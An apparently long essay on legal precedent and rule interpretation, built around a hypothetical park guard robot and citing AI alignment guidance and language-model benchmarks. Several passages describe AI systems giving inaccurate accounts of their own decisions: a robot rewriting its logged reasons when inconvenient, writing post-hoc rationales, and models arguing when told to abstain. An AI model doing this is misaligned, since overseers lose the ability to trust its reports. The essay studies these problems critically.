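A court's reason for its decision, and any larger set of factors that includes that reason, outranks every combination of opposing factors in that case. A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks one set of factors above another and also ranks the second above the first. A court may decide a new case either way if adding its decision and reason keeps the collection consistent. If every available reason for one side would make the collection inconsistent, the other side must win.

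Under both models, the moped decisions are inconsistent if the admitted and excluded mopeds had the same factors, because the next moped with those factors would have to be both admitted and excluded. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes the same problem in a trade secrets dispute, where one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and another requires a decision for the defendant.

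### Three charity groups

Three groups ask for an exception to the park's noise limit. The robot grants one to Group 1 and then has to decide whether to grant one to each of the other two.

| Group | Factors for an exception | Factors against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exception granted) | Charity, annual | Loud |
| 2 | Charity | Loud |
| 3 | Charity | Loud, weekly |

Under the result model, Group 2 cannot insist on an exception. The precedent, Group 1's case, had two factors in its favour, charity and annual. Group 2 has only one of them, so its case is weaker and the robot may decide either way.

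Under the reason model, the answer depends on the reason the robot recorded for Group 1. If the reason was "charity" alone, that case ranks charity above loud. The only ground for refusing Group 2 is that its scooters are loud, and refusing on that ground would contradict the earlier decision by ranking loud above charity. The robot must therefore grant the exception. But if the recorded reason was "charity and annual", the precedent ranks only the two factors together above loud. The robot could then refuse Group 2 without contradiction, because noise could still outweigh charity alone.

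Group 3's picnic is weekly, and Group 1's was not, so the robot can distinguish the two cases even if its recorded reason in the first was "charity". If it refuses Group 3 because the picnic is weekly, it ranks weekly above charity. Together with the precedent, this gives the consistent order weekly, charity, loud. The robot may not refuse Group 3 merely for being loud, because the precedent ranks charity above loud. It may also grant the exception, since the model limits only the reasons it can give.

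Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives a similar example about an airline. A court rules that the airline may refuse to carry a passenger's pet crocodile because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk, even though it is on a leash or in a cage. Another passenger then wants to bring an assistance dog, which is also restrained and poses a risk. The court can rule for this passenger on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, but not on the ground that it is restrained, because the first ruling already treated the risk as outweighing that reason.

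These results depend on how the cases are described. The models show what follows from a list of factors, but people still have to argue about what belongs on the list. For example, Group 2's picnic is not annual, and the table treats this as the absence of a factor in the group's favour. If the association had instead listed "not annual" as a factor against an exception, the robot could have used it to distinguish Group 2 as well.

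Araszkiewicz finds a similar difference in civil-law systems, where courts mainly interpret statutes. A court may decide only that certain things fall under an expression, or it may give criteria for deciding what does. If the robot rules only that mini-mopeds are vehicles, people can still argue about electric skateboards. But if it rules that anything with a motor and a seat is a vehicle, there is a strong argument for applying the same criteria to the skateboard.

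### Changing the recorded reason

A court can also avoid a precedent by reinterpreting it. Faced with Group 2, the robot might claim that Group 1's exception depended on the picnic being annual as well as charitable, although the robot recorded only "charity" at the time. Group 2 would then lose its claim. Mullins calls this "restrictive reinterpretation" and assumes that real courts do it. It differs from distinguishing Group 3 because the robot relies on an old fact about Group 1 rather than a new fact about the later group.

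If courts can reinterpret the reasons recorded in precedents without limit, they can expand every reason until it includes all the factors that favoured the winner. Mullins shows that the reason model then collapses into the result model, and the reason a court gave no longer constrains anyone. He defends the reason model by treating such reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, which needs a different justification from distinguishing. He also proposes further constraints on when courts may do it.

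If an AI system keeps a log of its reasons but can edit an old entry whenever the reason becomes inconvenient, the log does not protect Group 2. The association should keep the original entry and require the robot to state openly when it departs from it.

Measurements cause a similar collapse. The models above treat "loud" as either present or absent, but the robot measures loudness in decibels. Horty reports in *Modifying the reason model* (2020) that when he extended the reason model to facts that come in degrees, it unexpectedly turned into the result model. Suppose the robot granted Group 1 an exception at 75.1 dB because the picnic was for charity. Under the result model, that decision does not bind the robot when another charity group reaches 75.2 dB, because the second group is slightly louder. The paper proposes a modified reason model that remains distinct from the result model.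 As a simpler precaution, the robot could record that it regarded any excess below, say, one decibel as trivial.

### Consistency without reasons

A system can be consistent with precedent without reasoning from precedents. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) compares collections of cases with classifiers, programs that assign outcomes to combinations of factors. It proves that a collection is consistent exactly when some classifier can reproduce its decisions, cover every possible combination of factors, and keep an outcome the same when a case gains factors that favour that outcome or loses factors that oppose it.

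Under the reason model, the classifier must also reach the same outcome in a pared-down version of each precedent. This version keeps the court's reason and all the opposing factors but drops the winner's other factors. If the recorded reason for Group 1's exception was "charity", removing "annual" leaves exactly Group 2's case, so the classifier must grant Group 2 an exception too.

This suggests a way to test a neural network that gives no arguments. The technician could take the description of a group that the network admitted, make its scooters quieter and check that the network still admits it. Changing the colour of the scooters should not affect the decision. A network that failed either test would be treating people differently without a relevant reason, as the robot may have done with the mopeds.

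Passing the test would prove less than failing it. A robot that had refused every group from the beginning would pass, because its decisions would never conflict. The test also works only if the technician knows the relevant factors, and a group that lost can't learn the reason from it.

### How language models argue from cases

Computer models of precedent have long used a three-step pattern. As Bench-Capon describes it, one side cites a precedent, and the other side distinguishes it or offers a counterexample. The first side then replies that the difference is unimportant, or distinguishes the counterexample. For example, Group 2 could cite Group 1's exception, a resident could reply that Group 1 came only once a year, and Group 2 could answer that the robot had relied on charity alone.

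Zhang, Gray and colleagues tested language models on this pattern in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (2025). They gave eight models the factors of a current case and two precedents and asked for all three steps. Another model then extracted the factors from each argument so the researchers could compare them with those in the original cases. When the cases supported an argument, the models were over 90% accurate at avoiding invented factors, but they often left out relevant ones.

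The models did worse when they should have made no argument. In one test, the current case shared no factors with the precedents, and the models were instructed to stop if they found no basis for an argument. Most of them argued anyway. A robot that did this would offer an irrelevant precedent to any group that asked for one, and the residents would have to notice that the two cases had nothing in common.

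Leaving out a fact can be as harmful as inventing one. If the robot leaves out that Group 3 wants to come every week, the group looks just like Group 2, and under the reason model the robot would have to grant an exception that it was actually free to refuse.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish precedents. The models were good at listing the differences between two cases. They were less reliable at using a hierarchy of legal concepts to work out how a difference supported an argument, with accuracies from about 65% to 92%. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 34% when they had to combine these steps to identify the significant differences. They also tended to use more computation on wrong answers than on right ones.

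A model might easily notice that Group 2's picnic is not annual but fail to work out whether that matters. The difference would matter less if Group 2 could show in some other way that it would seldom disturb the residents, for instance by agreeing to come only once.

Both studies gave the models a list of factors. In a real dispute, a system would first have to find the factors in a messy account of what happened, so the tests leave out part of the difficulty. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The tests measure consistency with the cases supplied, which is a separate issue from the tendency of answers to change when someone rewords a question.

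### Whose past decisions bind an AI system

The models of precedent start from a given collection of decisions, but someone has to choose which decisions to include. The guard robot could rely on the association's rulings, decisions about other parks or its own earlier decisions.

The association's rulings have the best claim to be followed, because the association made the rule. Bench-Capon stresses that people with the authority to do so gradually fix the boundaries of an open-textured term. He imagines a benefit for pensioners whose homes are "hard to heat". Common sense does not settle which homes qualify, because the courts might have decided that any home with a resident over eighty counts. A program that ignored such decisions would give pensioners wrong answers, even if its own interpretation of "hard to heat" were reasonable.

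Decisions about other parks have much less authority. The robot that banned the quiet electric motorcycle used a neural network trained on such decisions, although this park's rule was about noise. Those decisions had in effect become precedents for people who had no part in making them.

Araszkiewicz lists questions that lawyers ask before relying on an earlier case, and asking them would have exposed the problem. Does the earlier provision have the same goal? Does it belong to the same branch of law and the same jurisdiction? Is the decision too old to be relevant, or too recent to be well established? Did a higher court make it, and is it final? Earlier decisions generally do not bind courts in civil-law countries, but lawyers there still ask these questions because decisions of the highest courts are very persuasive. The robot could likewise treat other parks as a source of arguments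 that the association is free to reject.

The robot's own decisions are the hardest to classify. Nobody gave the robot authority to make law for the park, which counts against treating its decisions as precedents. But visitors experience those decisions as the rule, and Group 2 has a fair complaint if the robot ignores the reason it gave Group 1 a week earlier. One solution is to require the robot to follow or distinguish its past decisions, while allowing the association to set them aside.

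Even this is risky, since a robot can make thousands of small decisions before anybody reviews one. Human courts work slowly, and a losing party can often appeal. The association could reduce the risk by counting a decision as a precedent only after a person has reviewed it. The robot could flag decisions that rely on a new reason.

### Rules plus cases

People could also supply precedents before a system starts work. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) proposes this for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Developers train models on principles such as fairness, but a general principle does not specify how to apply it. Caputo's answer draws on Hart's view that decision-makers use discretion to fill the gaps in a rule, and that earlier decisions guide later ones. As precedents accumulate around a term, people can work out the status of a new case from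 where it falls among the old ones.

He combines this with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that people can agree on a concrete decision without agreeing on why it is right. Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements" and thinks they help people with different values live under the same law.

In Caputo's proposal, members of the public help choose principles for a model, as some had already done in Anthropic's Collective Constitution project. When a person selects a principle, a language model generates examples of how the principle might apply in different circumstances. The person then marks the examples that match their understanding of it. Researchers could compare the answers to find cases that people decide the same way despite choosing different principles.

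The residents could do this with their exception clause by having a model describe an ambulance, a charity picnic and a wedding with a loud band, then marking which ones deserve an exception. They would probably learn more about their disagreements this way than by debating the word "ethical".

However, the two halves of the proposal conflict. Suppose two residents both approve of Group 1's exception, one because the picnic is for charity and the other because it happens once a year. They have an incompletely theorized agreement but no common reason to record. Only the result model can then apply, and it doesn't settle Group 2's case, on which the residents disagree. To get more guidance from the same cases, they would have to discuss their reasons, which might end their agreement.

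Caputo acknowledges other limits. A language model may generate mostly typical examples, although borderline ones would be the most useful. People may also find it harder to decide how much weight a precedent should have than to judge a concrete case. His paper reports no experiments, so it is not known whether models trained this way would interpret principles better.

### What developers tell their models

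Caputo complained that existing methods left AI systems to interpret principles themselves. Developers have since published more guidance. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles for Claude with a long constitution that explains the company's reasoning. Where the constitution requires interpretation, Claude should use the reading that makes the document into "the most coherent version of itself". To decide which reading does so, Claude should consider the text, Anthropic's explanations and views about particular cases, and its own understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions.

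This is close to Dworkin's approach, except that it gives the author's intentions an explicit role. It also lets particular cases help fix the meaning of general statements, as in Caputo's proposal. But the instruction does not rank these sources, and they can conflict. If an explanation suggests a broad reading and a view about one case suggests a narrow one, Claude has to decide which makes the document more coherent. The instruction also does not list Claude's earlier answers among the sources, so it does not by itself entitle a user who received one reading yesterday to the same reading today.

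OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, relies more on hierarchy. In its 2025 versions, OpenAI's own rules outrank instructions from developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions outrank users'. An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher one, or if a later instruction at the same level replaces it. These are the principles of authority and recency from Bench-Capon's list. The document also contains sample conversations with better and worse replies, so it already combines rules with cases, although OpenAI decides which reply is better.

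A hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, but only after the model has interpreted them. If a developer forbids "medical advice" and a user asks how to treat a blister, the developer's instruction ranks higher, but the model still has to decide whether first aid is medical advice. Written guidance on how to read a rule may not make models agree on such questions. He et al. found that it removed some disagreements and created others.

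### Correcting past errors

One objection to consistency is that a system that follows its past decisions will repeat its past mistakes. How serious this is depends on the kind of mistake.

Mistakes of fact are the easiest to correct. If it turns out that Group 1 kept the money it raised, the decision in its favour loses its basis, and correcting it does not affect any group that really raises money for charity. If the robot has saved its arguments, the association can also find any other decision that relied on the same false premise.

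A mistake about the weight of reasons is harder to deal with. The association may come to think that charity should never have outweighed noise. The robot can limit the effect of the mistake by distinguishing Group 3's case and refusing the group because its picnic is weekly. The legal philosophers A.W.B. Simpson and Joseph Raz described two conditions on narrowing an earlier rule this way. The later court may only add restrictions, and the narrower rule must still give the original result in the original case. The robot could add "unless they come every week" to the rule "charity groups may exceed the limit". But if Group 1 had brought twelve scooters, the robot could not add "if they bring fewer than ten", because Group 1 would then have lost.

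A decision-maker cannot distinguish the Group 1 decision when a new group has exactly the same factors. To refuse the new group, someone has to overrule the earlier decision, which means declaring it wrong and ending its authority. Legal systems restrict who can do this. In general, a lower court may distinguish a higher court's decision but may not overrule it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered itself bound by its own decisions until 1966, when it announced that it would depart from them when it appeared right to do so.

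A similar division would suit the park: the robot could distinguish earlier decisions, but only the association could overrule them. If Mullins is right that restrictive reinterpretation is a kind of overruling, the robot should also ask the association before adding "annual" to the reason it gave Group 1.

Coherence can give the association grounds for overruling a past decision. Dworkin allowed judges to treat some past decisions that did not fit their principles as mistakes. If the robot has refused dozens of exceptions to protect the residents' quiet and granted one that no principle can reconcile with the rest, the association has a reason to reject that exception. But an interpreter who can call any awkward decision a mistake can make almost any set of principles fit, so the association should also explain what was wrong with the decision it rejects.

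No method of following or overruling earlier decisions corrects a bad rule. Licato accepts that a system may justify bad actions by correctly interpreting a bad rule. He suggests that rule writers could use a system capable of interpretation to test whether a proposed rule would permit anything that conflicts with other rules or ethical guidelines.

Overruling means that the association treats later groups differently from Group 1. This difference in treatment is easier to justify than the one between the mopeds, because the association can explain what it now thinks it got wrong. It can also announce the change before the next group sends out its invitations.

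## Consequences for future cases

The association can warn the next group about a change of policy only if its reasons apply to more than one group. According to Licato, a good argument must guide later decision-makers in this way and address the possible consequences of the reading it supports. In the scooter case, Licato worries that an exception for the first group may require similar exceptions later, and that together the exceptions would violate the spirit of the rule.

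An argument can meet one of these demands and fail the other. If the robot admits the scooters "because charity deserves support", every later charity can tell how it would be treated, but the robot has not considered how many charities there are. If it admits them because one noisy afternoon will do little harm, it has considered the effects, but a second group cannot tell whether its afternoon would also count as harmless.

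### Reasons that apply to more than one case

MacCormick held that judges must decide today's case on grounds they are willing to use again in similar cases, which he called formal justice in 1978. Spaak (2006) explains in *Deduction, Legal Reasoning, and the Rule of Law*, a review of MacCormick's later work, that this requires universalisability, which means that whatever justifies a decision in one case must count as a reason in every relevantly similar case.

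MacCormick's example is King Solomon, who had to decide which of two women was a child's mother. Solomon threatened to cut the child in two, and gave it to the woman who begged him not to. His ruling rested on a general reason, although it looks like a flash of insight into one unusual case. He used the threat only to find out who the mother was, and then ruled that she should have the child because she was its mother. If that reason is good, it applies to any mother and child.

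A motive need not apply to every similar case. A human guard might let the riders in because they are polite. But if he offers their politeness as a justification, he must also admit the next polite group, no matter how loud its scooters are.

Universalisability is a weak test on its own. A ruling that admits all green scooters passes it, as does a very specific one for annual charity picnics with at most twelve scooters. Spaak thinks hard cases call for a stronger version, borrowed from the philosopher J.L. Mackie, in which judges ask whether they would still accept the ruling in the other party's position. For example, judges deciding whether a ban on racial discrimination rules out an affirmative action plan should ask how they would view the plan if the plaintiff were of another race. Spaak does not expect them to imagine having different convictions. The association could apply the same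 test by asking whether it would still make the exception if the scooter group supported a charity that most residents dislike. If not, charity was not its real reason for granting the exception.

One must also decide which cases are similar. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer calls the maxim that like cases should be treated alike largely useless without a substantive criterion of likeness. A ground for a decision guides future cases only if it identifies the features that matter. "This picnic deserves an exception" identifies no such features, unlike "an annual event for charity may slightly exceed the limit."

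MacCormick's requirement concerns what today's judge is willing to do again, but someone else may decide the next case. Schauer (2007), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, stresses that a precedent binds even a decision-maker who disagrees with it, whereas one can decline to draw an ordinary analogy. Whoever writes a ground should therefore imagine a reader who would have preferred the opposite decision. If the robot writes that "worthy" causes merit an exception, a successor who dislikes scooters can find almost every cause unworthy.

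### Legal and behavioural consequences

A clear ground for a decision can still be a bad one, so an AI system also has to consider what would follow from adopting it. MacCormick was interested in the consequences of the general ruling more than in what happens to the parties. *The role of Arguments from Consequences in Practical Argumentation* (Feteris, 2001) describes his method as examining the decisions a judge would have to give in other cases covered by the same ruling.

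A ruling's legal consequences for future cases differ from its effects on behaviour. If an AI system rules that annual charity events may exceed the noise limit, it follows that a dog shelter is allowed to hold a loud picnic once a year, whether or not it ever wants to. Whether the shelter will apply to hold one, and whether other clubs will start calling themselves charities, are questions about behaviour.

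MacCormick thought courts cared mostly about legal consequences. He cited *Regina v. Dudley & Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors stood trial for murder after killing and eating the cabin boy. The defence argued that a man might kill another to save his own life. The court feared that such a principle could become a "legal cloak for unbridled passion and atrocious crime". MacCormick read this as an objection to what an acquittal would declare lawful, not as a prediction that more sailors would kill.

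Spaak doubts that judges usually think this way. In the *London Tramways* case of 1898, Lord Halsbury defended the rule that the House of Lords must follow its own decisions with a claim about what would happen in practice. He warned that letting people reargue every question and leaving their dealings in doubt would cause "disastrous inconvenience". Spaak concludes that MacCormick's account needs qualifying, and the park example supports his conclusion, since residents will care about how much noise they actually hear.

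The American legal philosopher Robert Summers gave more weight to behavioural effects. In Feteris's summary, he wanted judges to predict how each possible decision would affect the parties, other people close to the case and people in similar situations later, and then to ask whether those effects serve a social goal, such as public health or general safety. The private aims of a party or the judge do not count. Unlike MacCormick, Summers would therefore want the robot to consider the resident whose garden adjoins this year's picnic.

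Feteris breaks an argument from consequences into levels, which show where an opponent can attack it. An argument against an exception for annual charity events might run as follows:

1. Reading "reasonable exceptions" to cover these events would lead to many noisy days, and that would be undesirable.
2. It would be undesirable because the rule's goal is a quiet park.
3. That goal is worth protecting because it fits the principles behind the association's other rules.

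The riders could deny the prediction at the first level by showing that few charities own scooters. Or they could accept it and reply at the second level that the rule's goal is residents' enjoyment, which a picnic may increase. A mere warning of "chaos" would give them nothing definite to answer.

### Forty charities and fifty small steps

The robot admits the scooter group because its event is annual and for charity. Suppose 40 charities in the area could each hold an annual event in the park. If they choose separate days, the same reason would allow 40 noisy days a year. There are about 44 weekend days between May and September, so the residents could lose nearly every summer weekend, even though each event happens only once a year.

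The word "annual" limits the number of events per group but not the total, so the exception could be larger than it seems. Licato suggests a different reason for the exception, that the event is rare and residents would not mind a single day of noise. This reason is also incomplete, because the robot must specify whether an event has to be rare for the group or for the park.

| Ground for admitting the first group | Noisy days a year that the ground could allow |
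|---|---|
| The event is for charity | 365 |
| The event is for charity and annual | 40 |
| Noise from such events is rare in the park as a whole | A handful |

The last ground protects the residents best, but it leaves the robot with more applicants than places. Admitting whoever applies first would be universalisable, since any group could have been first, but it would favour groups that know the system. A draw would be fairer. In either case the robot needs to keep count of the requests it has granted. Otherwise it could approve all 40, because it is true of each request that one noisy day does little harm.

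The decibel argument raises a different problem. If the robot agrees that the scooters' 75.1 dB is close enough to the limit of 75, the next group may arrive at 75.2 dB and argue that this is close enough to the 75.1 it just allowed. Fifty such steps, each too small to hear, would raise the permitted level from 75 dB to 80 dB, more than tripling the sound power.

This happens only if each group may compare itself with the previous one. If the reason for an exception is that a device may exceed the limit by 0.1 dB, every device is compared with 75 dB and the exceptions stop at 75.1 dB. The riders' own analogy supports this version, because police who overlook a driver at 75.1 mph have not raised the limit to 75.1. The association would still have to explain why it tolerates 0.1 dB and not 0.2, but it could point to the accuracy of the robot's sound meter.

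### When slippery-slope arguments are sound

The resident who objects to the first 0.1 dB because of where it may lead is making a slippery-slope argument. Someone who makes such an argument can accept that the present decision would be harmless but claim that it makes a harmful later decision more likely. Schauer calls that later decision the "danger case".

A ruling that allows annual charity events already covers all 40 charities, so the residents could lose their weekends without any later ruling going further. The objection is therefore that the ruling is too broad, which one can check by reading it, and the 40 charities are not really an example of a slippery slope. A slippery-slope argument is harder to establish because it depends on what later decision-makers will do.

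In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman discuss the obvious reply that if the later decision is bad, we can refuse to make it when the time comes. The association could let in the scooters at 75.1 dB and turn away those at 80 dB. To answer this reply, the resident has to explain why refusing will be harder then than it is now.

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, analyses how one decision can make another more likely. When he later serialised the article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he emphasised that this can happen in many ways, not all of them psychological. For example, a register of gun owners would make it easier for a later government to confiscate guns, even if nobody's attitude to guns had changed.

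Several of Volokh's mechanisms could operate in the park. Once one charity has an exception, refusing another may look unfair. Volokh notes that judges may defer to the policy judgment behind an earlier decision even when that decision does not strictly bind them. The association might likewise come to assume that charity matters more than quiet because a past decision was based on that view.

The decibel steps fit what Volokh calls small change tolerance. Rules are often vague at the margins, and people who would resist a large change may accept a small one. No group could get from 75 dB to 80 in a single request. Whitman makes a similar point about vague terms in *The Constraining and Enabling Roles of Precedent* (2005), a post on the blog Agoraphilia. Precedent constrains later decisions but can also enable them, because a series of marginal rulings can extend a term to circumstances very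 unlike the original case.

People can also abandon a compromise because it is too much trouble to apply. Volokh's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of obscenity, which American law excludes from free speech protection. The Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing that exclusion, partly because the justices found the test for obscenity hard to administer. If the robot had to rank charities by merit, the association might tire of the appeals and admit every charity or none.

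A plausible mechanism is not enough, since the risk must also be large enough to justify refusing something harmless. Let *b* be the benefit of granting the present request, *c* the cost of the danger case and Δ*p* the amount by which granting the request raises the probability of the danger case. Other things equal, the slippery-slope argument succeeds if:

Δ*p* × *c* > *b*

Suppose, again with invented values, that the picnic is worth 1 unit to everyone concerned and a park full of 80 dB scooters would do them 30 units of harm. The association should refuse the picnic only if admitting it raises the probability of that outcome by more than about 3.3 percentage points. Only the increase matters, because if the association is going to relax the limit anyway, turning away the first group won't prevent the harm.

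A slippery-slope argument is also weaker if the decision-maker could grant the request in a way that blocks the slope. The resident has a good argument if the ground for the exception is "close enough to the last permitted level", because stopping at the thirtieth step would be no easier to justify than stopping at the twenty-ninth. The argument is much weaker if the ground is a fixed tolerance of 0.1 dB. It is therefore a reason to reject the first ground, but not necessarily the exception.

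In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, LaFollette complains that people who use slippery slope arguments may rely on several incompatible versions and switch to another when someone criticises the first. An AI system that warns of a slippery slope should commit to one version by specifying the danger case and explaining what would lead to it.

### Testing a ground with hypothetical cases

Lawyers look for such problems by imagining a situation that a proposed ground covers and asking whether they could accept the result. *The Forward-Looking Requirement of Formal Justice* (Del Mar 2015) describes MacCormick's consequential reasoning as testing possible rulings in this way. If the result is absurd, as Spaak puts it, the judge must reject or modify the ruling.

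His example concerns the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. A judge who applies it to a fraud case because fraud is a crime must also apply it to drug cases. A judge unwilling to do that has to find a principled difference between fraud and drug offences, or decide the fraud case on another ground.

The robot could develop its ground for the scooter exception like this:

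1. It starts with "charity events may exceed the limit". A charity rock concert at 110 dB would qualify, so it adds that the excess must be slight.
2. A charity that meets every Saturday would still qualify, so it adds that the event must be annual.
3. A scooter shop could hold an annual sale and give 1% of the takings to a hospital. The robot adds that raising money for charity must be the event's main purpose.
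4. Forty charities could still come on 40 different days, so it adds a limit on the total.

The original group must still qualify after each change to the ground, as when a court narrows a precedent. Hypothetical cases can also show that a ground is too narrow. A memorial ride for a resident who has died raises no money, but many people would think it at least as "ethical" as a picnic. If so, charity may be only one instance of a broader reason.

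How realistic a hypothetical case must be depends on what it is meant to test. The scooter shop is a good test of the principle even if no shop would exploit the exception, because it shows what the ground would permit. A prediction that shops will exploit the exception needs evidence that some are likely to. Someone who confuses testing a principle with predicting behavior may reject a sound objection as far-fetched, or spend a park's budget preventing something no shop is likely to do.

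The process has no natural end because, as Hart argued, nobody can foresee every combination of facts. But MacCormick allowed universal grounds to be defeasible, so the robot need not write an exception for every strange case it can imagine. It can stop when the remaining problems are unlikely enough to leave to whoever encounters them.

### Hypotheticals and forecasts from AI systems

Licato presents his idea of giving a draft rule a "test run" on an AI system as a possibility and reports no trials.

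Some experiments on other standards bear indirectly on this one. He and colleagues tried out their revised chatbot rules on thousands of conversations, which was in effect a test run on a larger scale than any committee could manage. But the conversations were real, so the models did not have to generate the awkward cases themselves.

Inventing useful cases requires recognizing which differences between cases matter. The models that Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues tested were much better at listing differences than at picking out the significant ones. A model with this weakness might produce a hundred variations on the charity picnic and leave a volunteer on the association's committee to find the few worth discussing.

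Janeček and Sartor treat undesirable consequences as one reason to doubt a reading that seems clear. The chatbot they questioned connected its readings of the park rule to different harms, but estimating how often a harm will occur is much harder.

None of these studies asked a model to invent hypothetical cases and then checked whether they exposed a flaw in a ruling, and none compared a model's forecast with what happened afterwards. Researchers could test hypothetical cases by giving a model the grounds of a court decision and checking whether the cases it invents anticipate the disputes that later led courts to narrow those grounds. The decision and the later disputes would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model might remember them. Forecasts would be easier to check in the park, where the robot could predict how many charities will apply next summer and the association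 could count them.

### One model in many parks

In Licato's story, the manufacturer sells its guard robots for general use, so the same model could interpret similar rules in many places. This raises the stakes of a single interpretation, even if the model is no more likely than a human guard to make a mistake.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 parks have the same noise rule and that any interpreter has a 10% chance of adopting the ground that allows 40 noisy days. If 1,000 human guards decide independently, about 100 parks will get the bad reading, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If one model decides for all the parks and reads the rule the same way everywhere, there is a 90% chance that no park gets the bad reading and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but with one model there is a 10% chance of the worst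 outcome, which is 40,000 noisy days a year.

Real models would fall between these extremes because their answers can change with the wording of a question, but their errors would still be correlated. This makes errors harder to notice, whereas when human guards disagree, a resident can point to the next park and ask why it is quieter. Loopholes also become more valuable, because once one scooter club discovers that the words "annual" and "charity" get it into a park, clubs near the other 999 parks can use them too.

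Uniformity also has benefits. Visitors know what to expect, and the manufacturer can correct a mistake everywhere with one update, whereas 1,000 guards would each need retraining. But somebody has to find the mistake, which is a reason to test a ground with hypothetical cases before the robots adopt it, and to try a new reading in a few parks first.

Asking what would happen if everyone decided this way is largely a thought experiment for a human judge, but when a single model decides cases in 1,000 parks, the answer is close to a description of what will happen.

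### Whether consequences are too uncertain to weigh

One objection to relying on a ruling's effects is that nobody can predict them well enough. Feteris reports that Summers accepted this for some cases, where he thought the causal link would be "far too speculative" to provide a good argument. The judge may then have to rely on what Summers called rightness reasons, which concern whether a decision accords with a moral norm, such as fairness to the parties.

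The objection does not apply to legal consequences. The robot can use a list of local charities to work out that its ground covers 40 of them, without predicting how many will come. Forty is therefore the upper limit, and if the association could tolerate 40 noisy days, it needs no forecast.

When the robot has to make a forecast, it can limit the damage if the forecast is wrong. It could grant exceptions for a single summer, count the events and complaints, and let the association reconsider. This works less well when people rely on a decision, as a charity would if it had already booked a band for the following year.

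An interpreter cannot avoid the uncertainty by ignoring the effects, because refusing every exception also has consequences that are hard to foresee, such as charities losing their main source of income. An interpreter who ignores the effects of both allowing and refusing exceptions is in practice treating them as equal.

People also disagree about which effects are good. Spaak points out that choosing the ruling with the best overall consequences is essentially a moral argument, and that asking which ruling best serves a statute's purpose gives a more determinate answer. In his later work, MacCormick put arguments from purpose last, after arguments from the text and from the rest of the legal system. The robot could therefore count noisy days and lost visits, which bear on the purpose of the noise rule, and ignore whether the scooter group's charity spends its money well.

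### Whether weighing consequences is the legislator's task

Dworkin objected for a different reason. According to Feteris, he thought judges must consider individuals' rights and should not focus on what a decision does for society in general. If the scooter group has a right to an exception, the prospect of 39 other groups is no reason to deny it.

According to Feteris, MacCormick and the British legal philosopher John Bell replied that arguments from principle can themselves rest on evaluating consequences in light of the goals that underlie the principles. In the park case, whether the group has a right to an exception depends on what "reasonable" means, and it is hard to decide what is reasonable without considering what the residents would have to put up with. The association also chose that wording and left exceptions to the robot's discretion, so it can hardly have meant the robot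 to ignore the noise that exceptions would cause.

Bell accepted that judges sometimes have to consider the long-term effects of new rules, much as a parliament does. He thought the law's existing goals and the community's attitudes constrain judges when they do this. A robot is less constrained, because nobody elected or appointed it to make policy and it may misjudge the community's attitudes.

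The objection is strongest against the last step in the robot's test, which limits the total number of noisy days. The robot can infer from the rule's purpose that 40 noisy days are too many, but not whether the right number is three or six, because the association has never decided how much quiet it would give up for charity. A court in this position can reject a ground that goes too far, but choosing a quota is closer to writing a new rule.

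The robot could therefore admit the scooters on the ground that no other charity has used the exception this year, and ask the association to set a numerical limit. It would have to ask promptly, because the second group to apply could not rely on that ground, and the robot would have no agreed basis for admitting or refusing it.

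## Whether the stated argument must be the real reason for the decision

Suppose the robot admits the scooters and records as its reason that no other charity has used the exception this year. The association will rely on that record when it sets a limit. But the robot may have decided because of the riders' smart uniforms and written the argument afterwards. Even if the argument met all five standards, the association would not know how the robot chooses.

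### Explanation and justification

It is possible to explain how a decision came about without justifying its acceptance, as with the technician and the mopeds, or to justify a decision without explaining how it came about, as when a lawyer defends a ruling she had no part in.

When an AI system gives reasons for its own decision, readers tend to take them as both a justification of the decision and an explanation of how the system reached it. As an explanation, they are faithful only if they match what produced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which a model's written steps correspond to the reasoning it actually used.

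An AI system can give a plausible reason for a decision that is not the real reason. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model's convincing rationale for a choice shows only that the model can write rationales, not that it has identified what led to the choice.

### The oracle

Persuasion is only part of Licato's case against his oracle, which gives the same readings as a system that argues but leaves out the arguments. In full, Licato reasons as follows:

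1. The oracle either generates and weighs interpretive arguments internally or does not.
2. If it does not, it has probably missed a crucial argument, so its readings will be worse than those of the system that argues.
3. If it does, it could simply publish those arguments, and it would then be a system that argues.
4. Even if this reasoning fails, the people with a stake in the rule will not accept readings that come without arguments.

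Step 2 conflicts with the set-up, in which both systems give the same readings. It makes more sense as a doubt that anyone could build an oracle that does not argue internally.

An experiment with small neural networks partly supports that doubt. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated a study that Bench-Capon had published in 1993. They trained networks on 2,400 invented applications for a welfare benefit with six conditions, and the networks decided about 99% of ordinary test cases correctly. They then tested the networks on cases in which a single condition settled the outcome. When that condition was the applicant's age or the distance to a hospital, the networks were right only 50% to 53% of the time, little better than guessing. They could still do well on the ordinary cases because ineligible applicants there usually failed several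 conditions at once.

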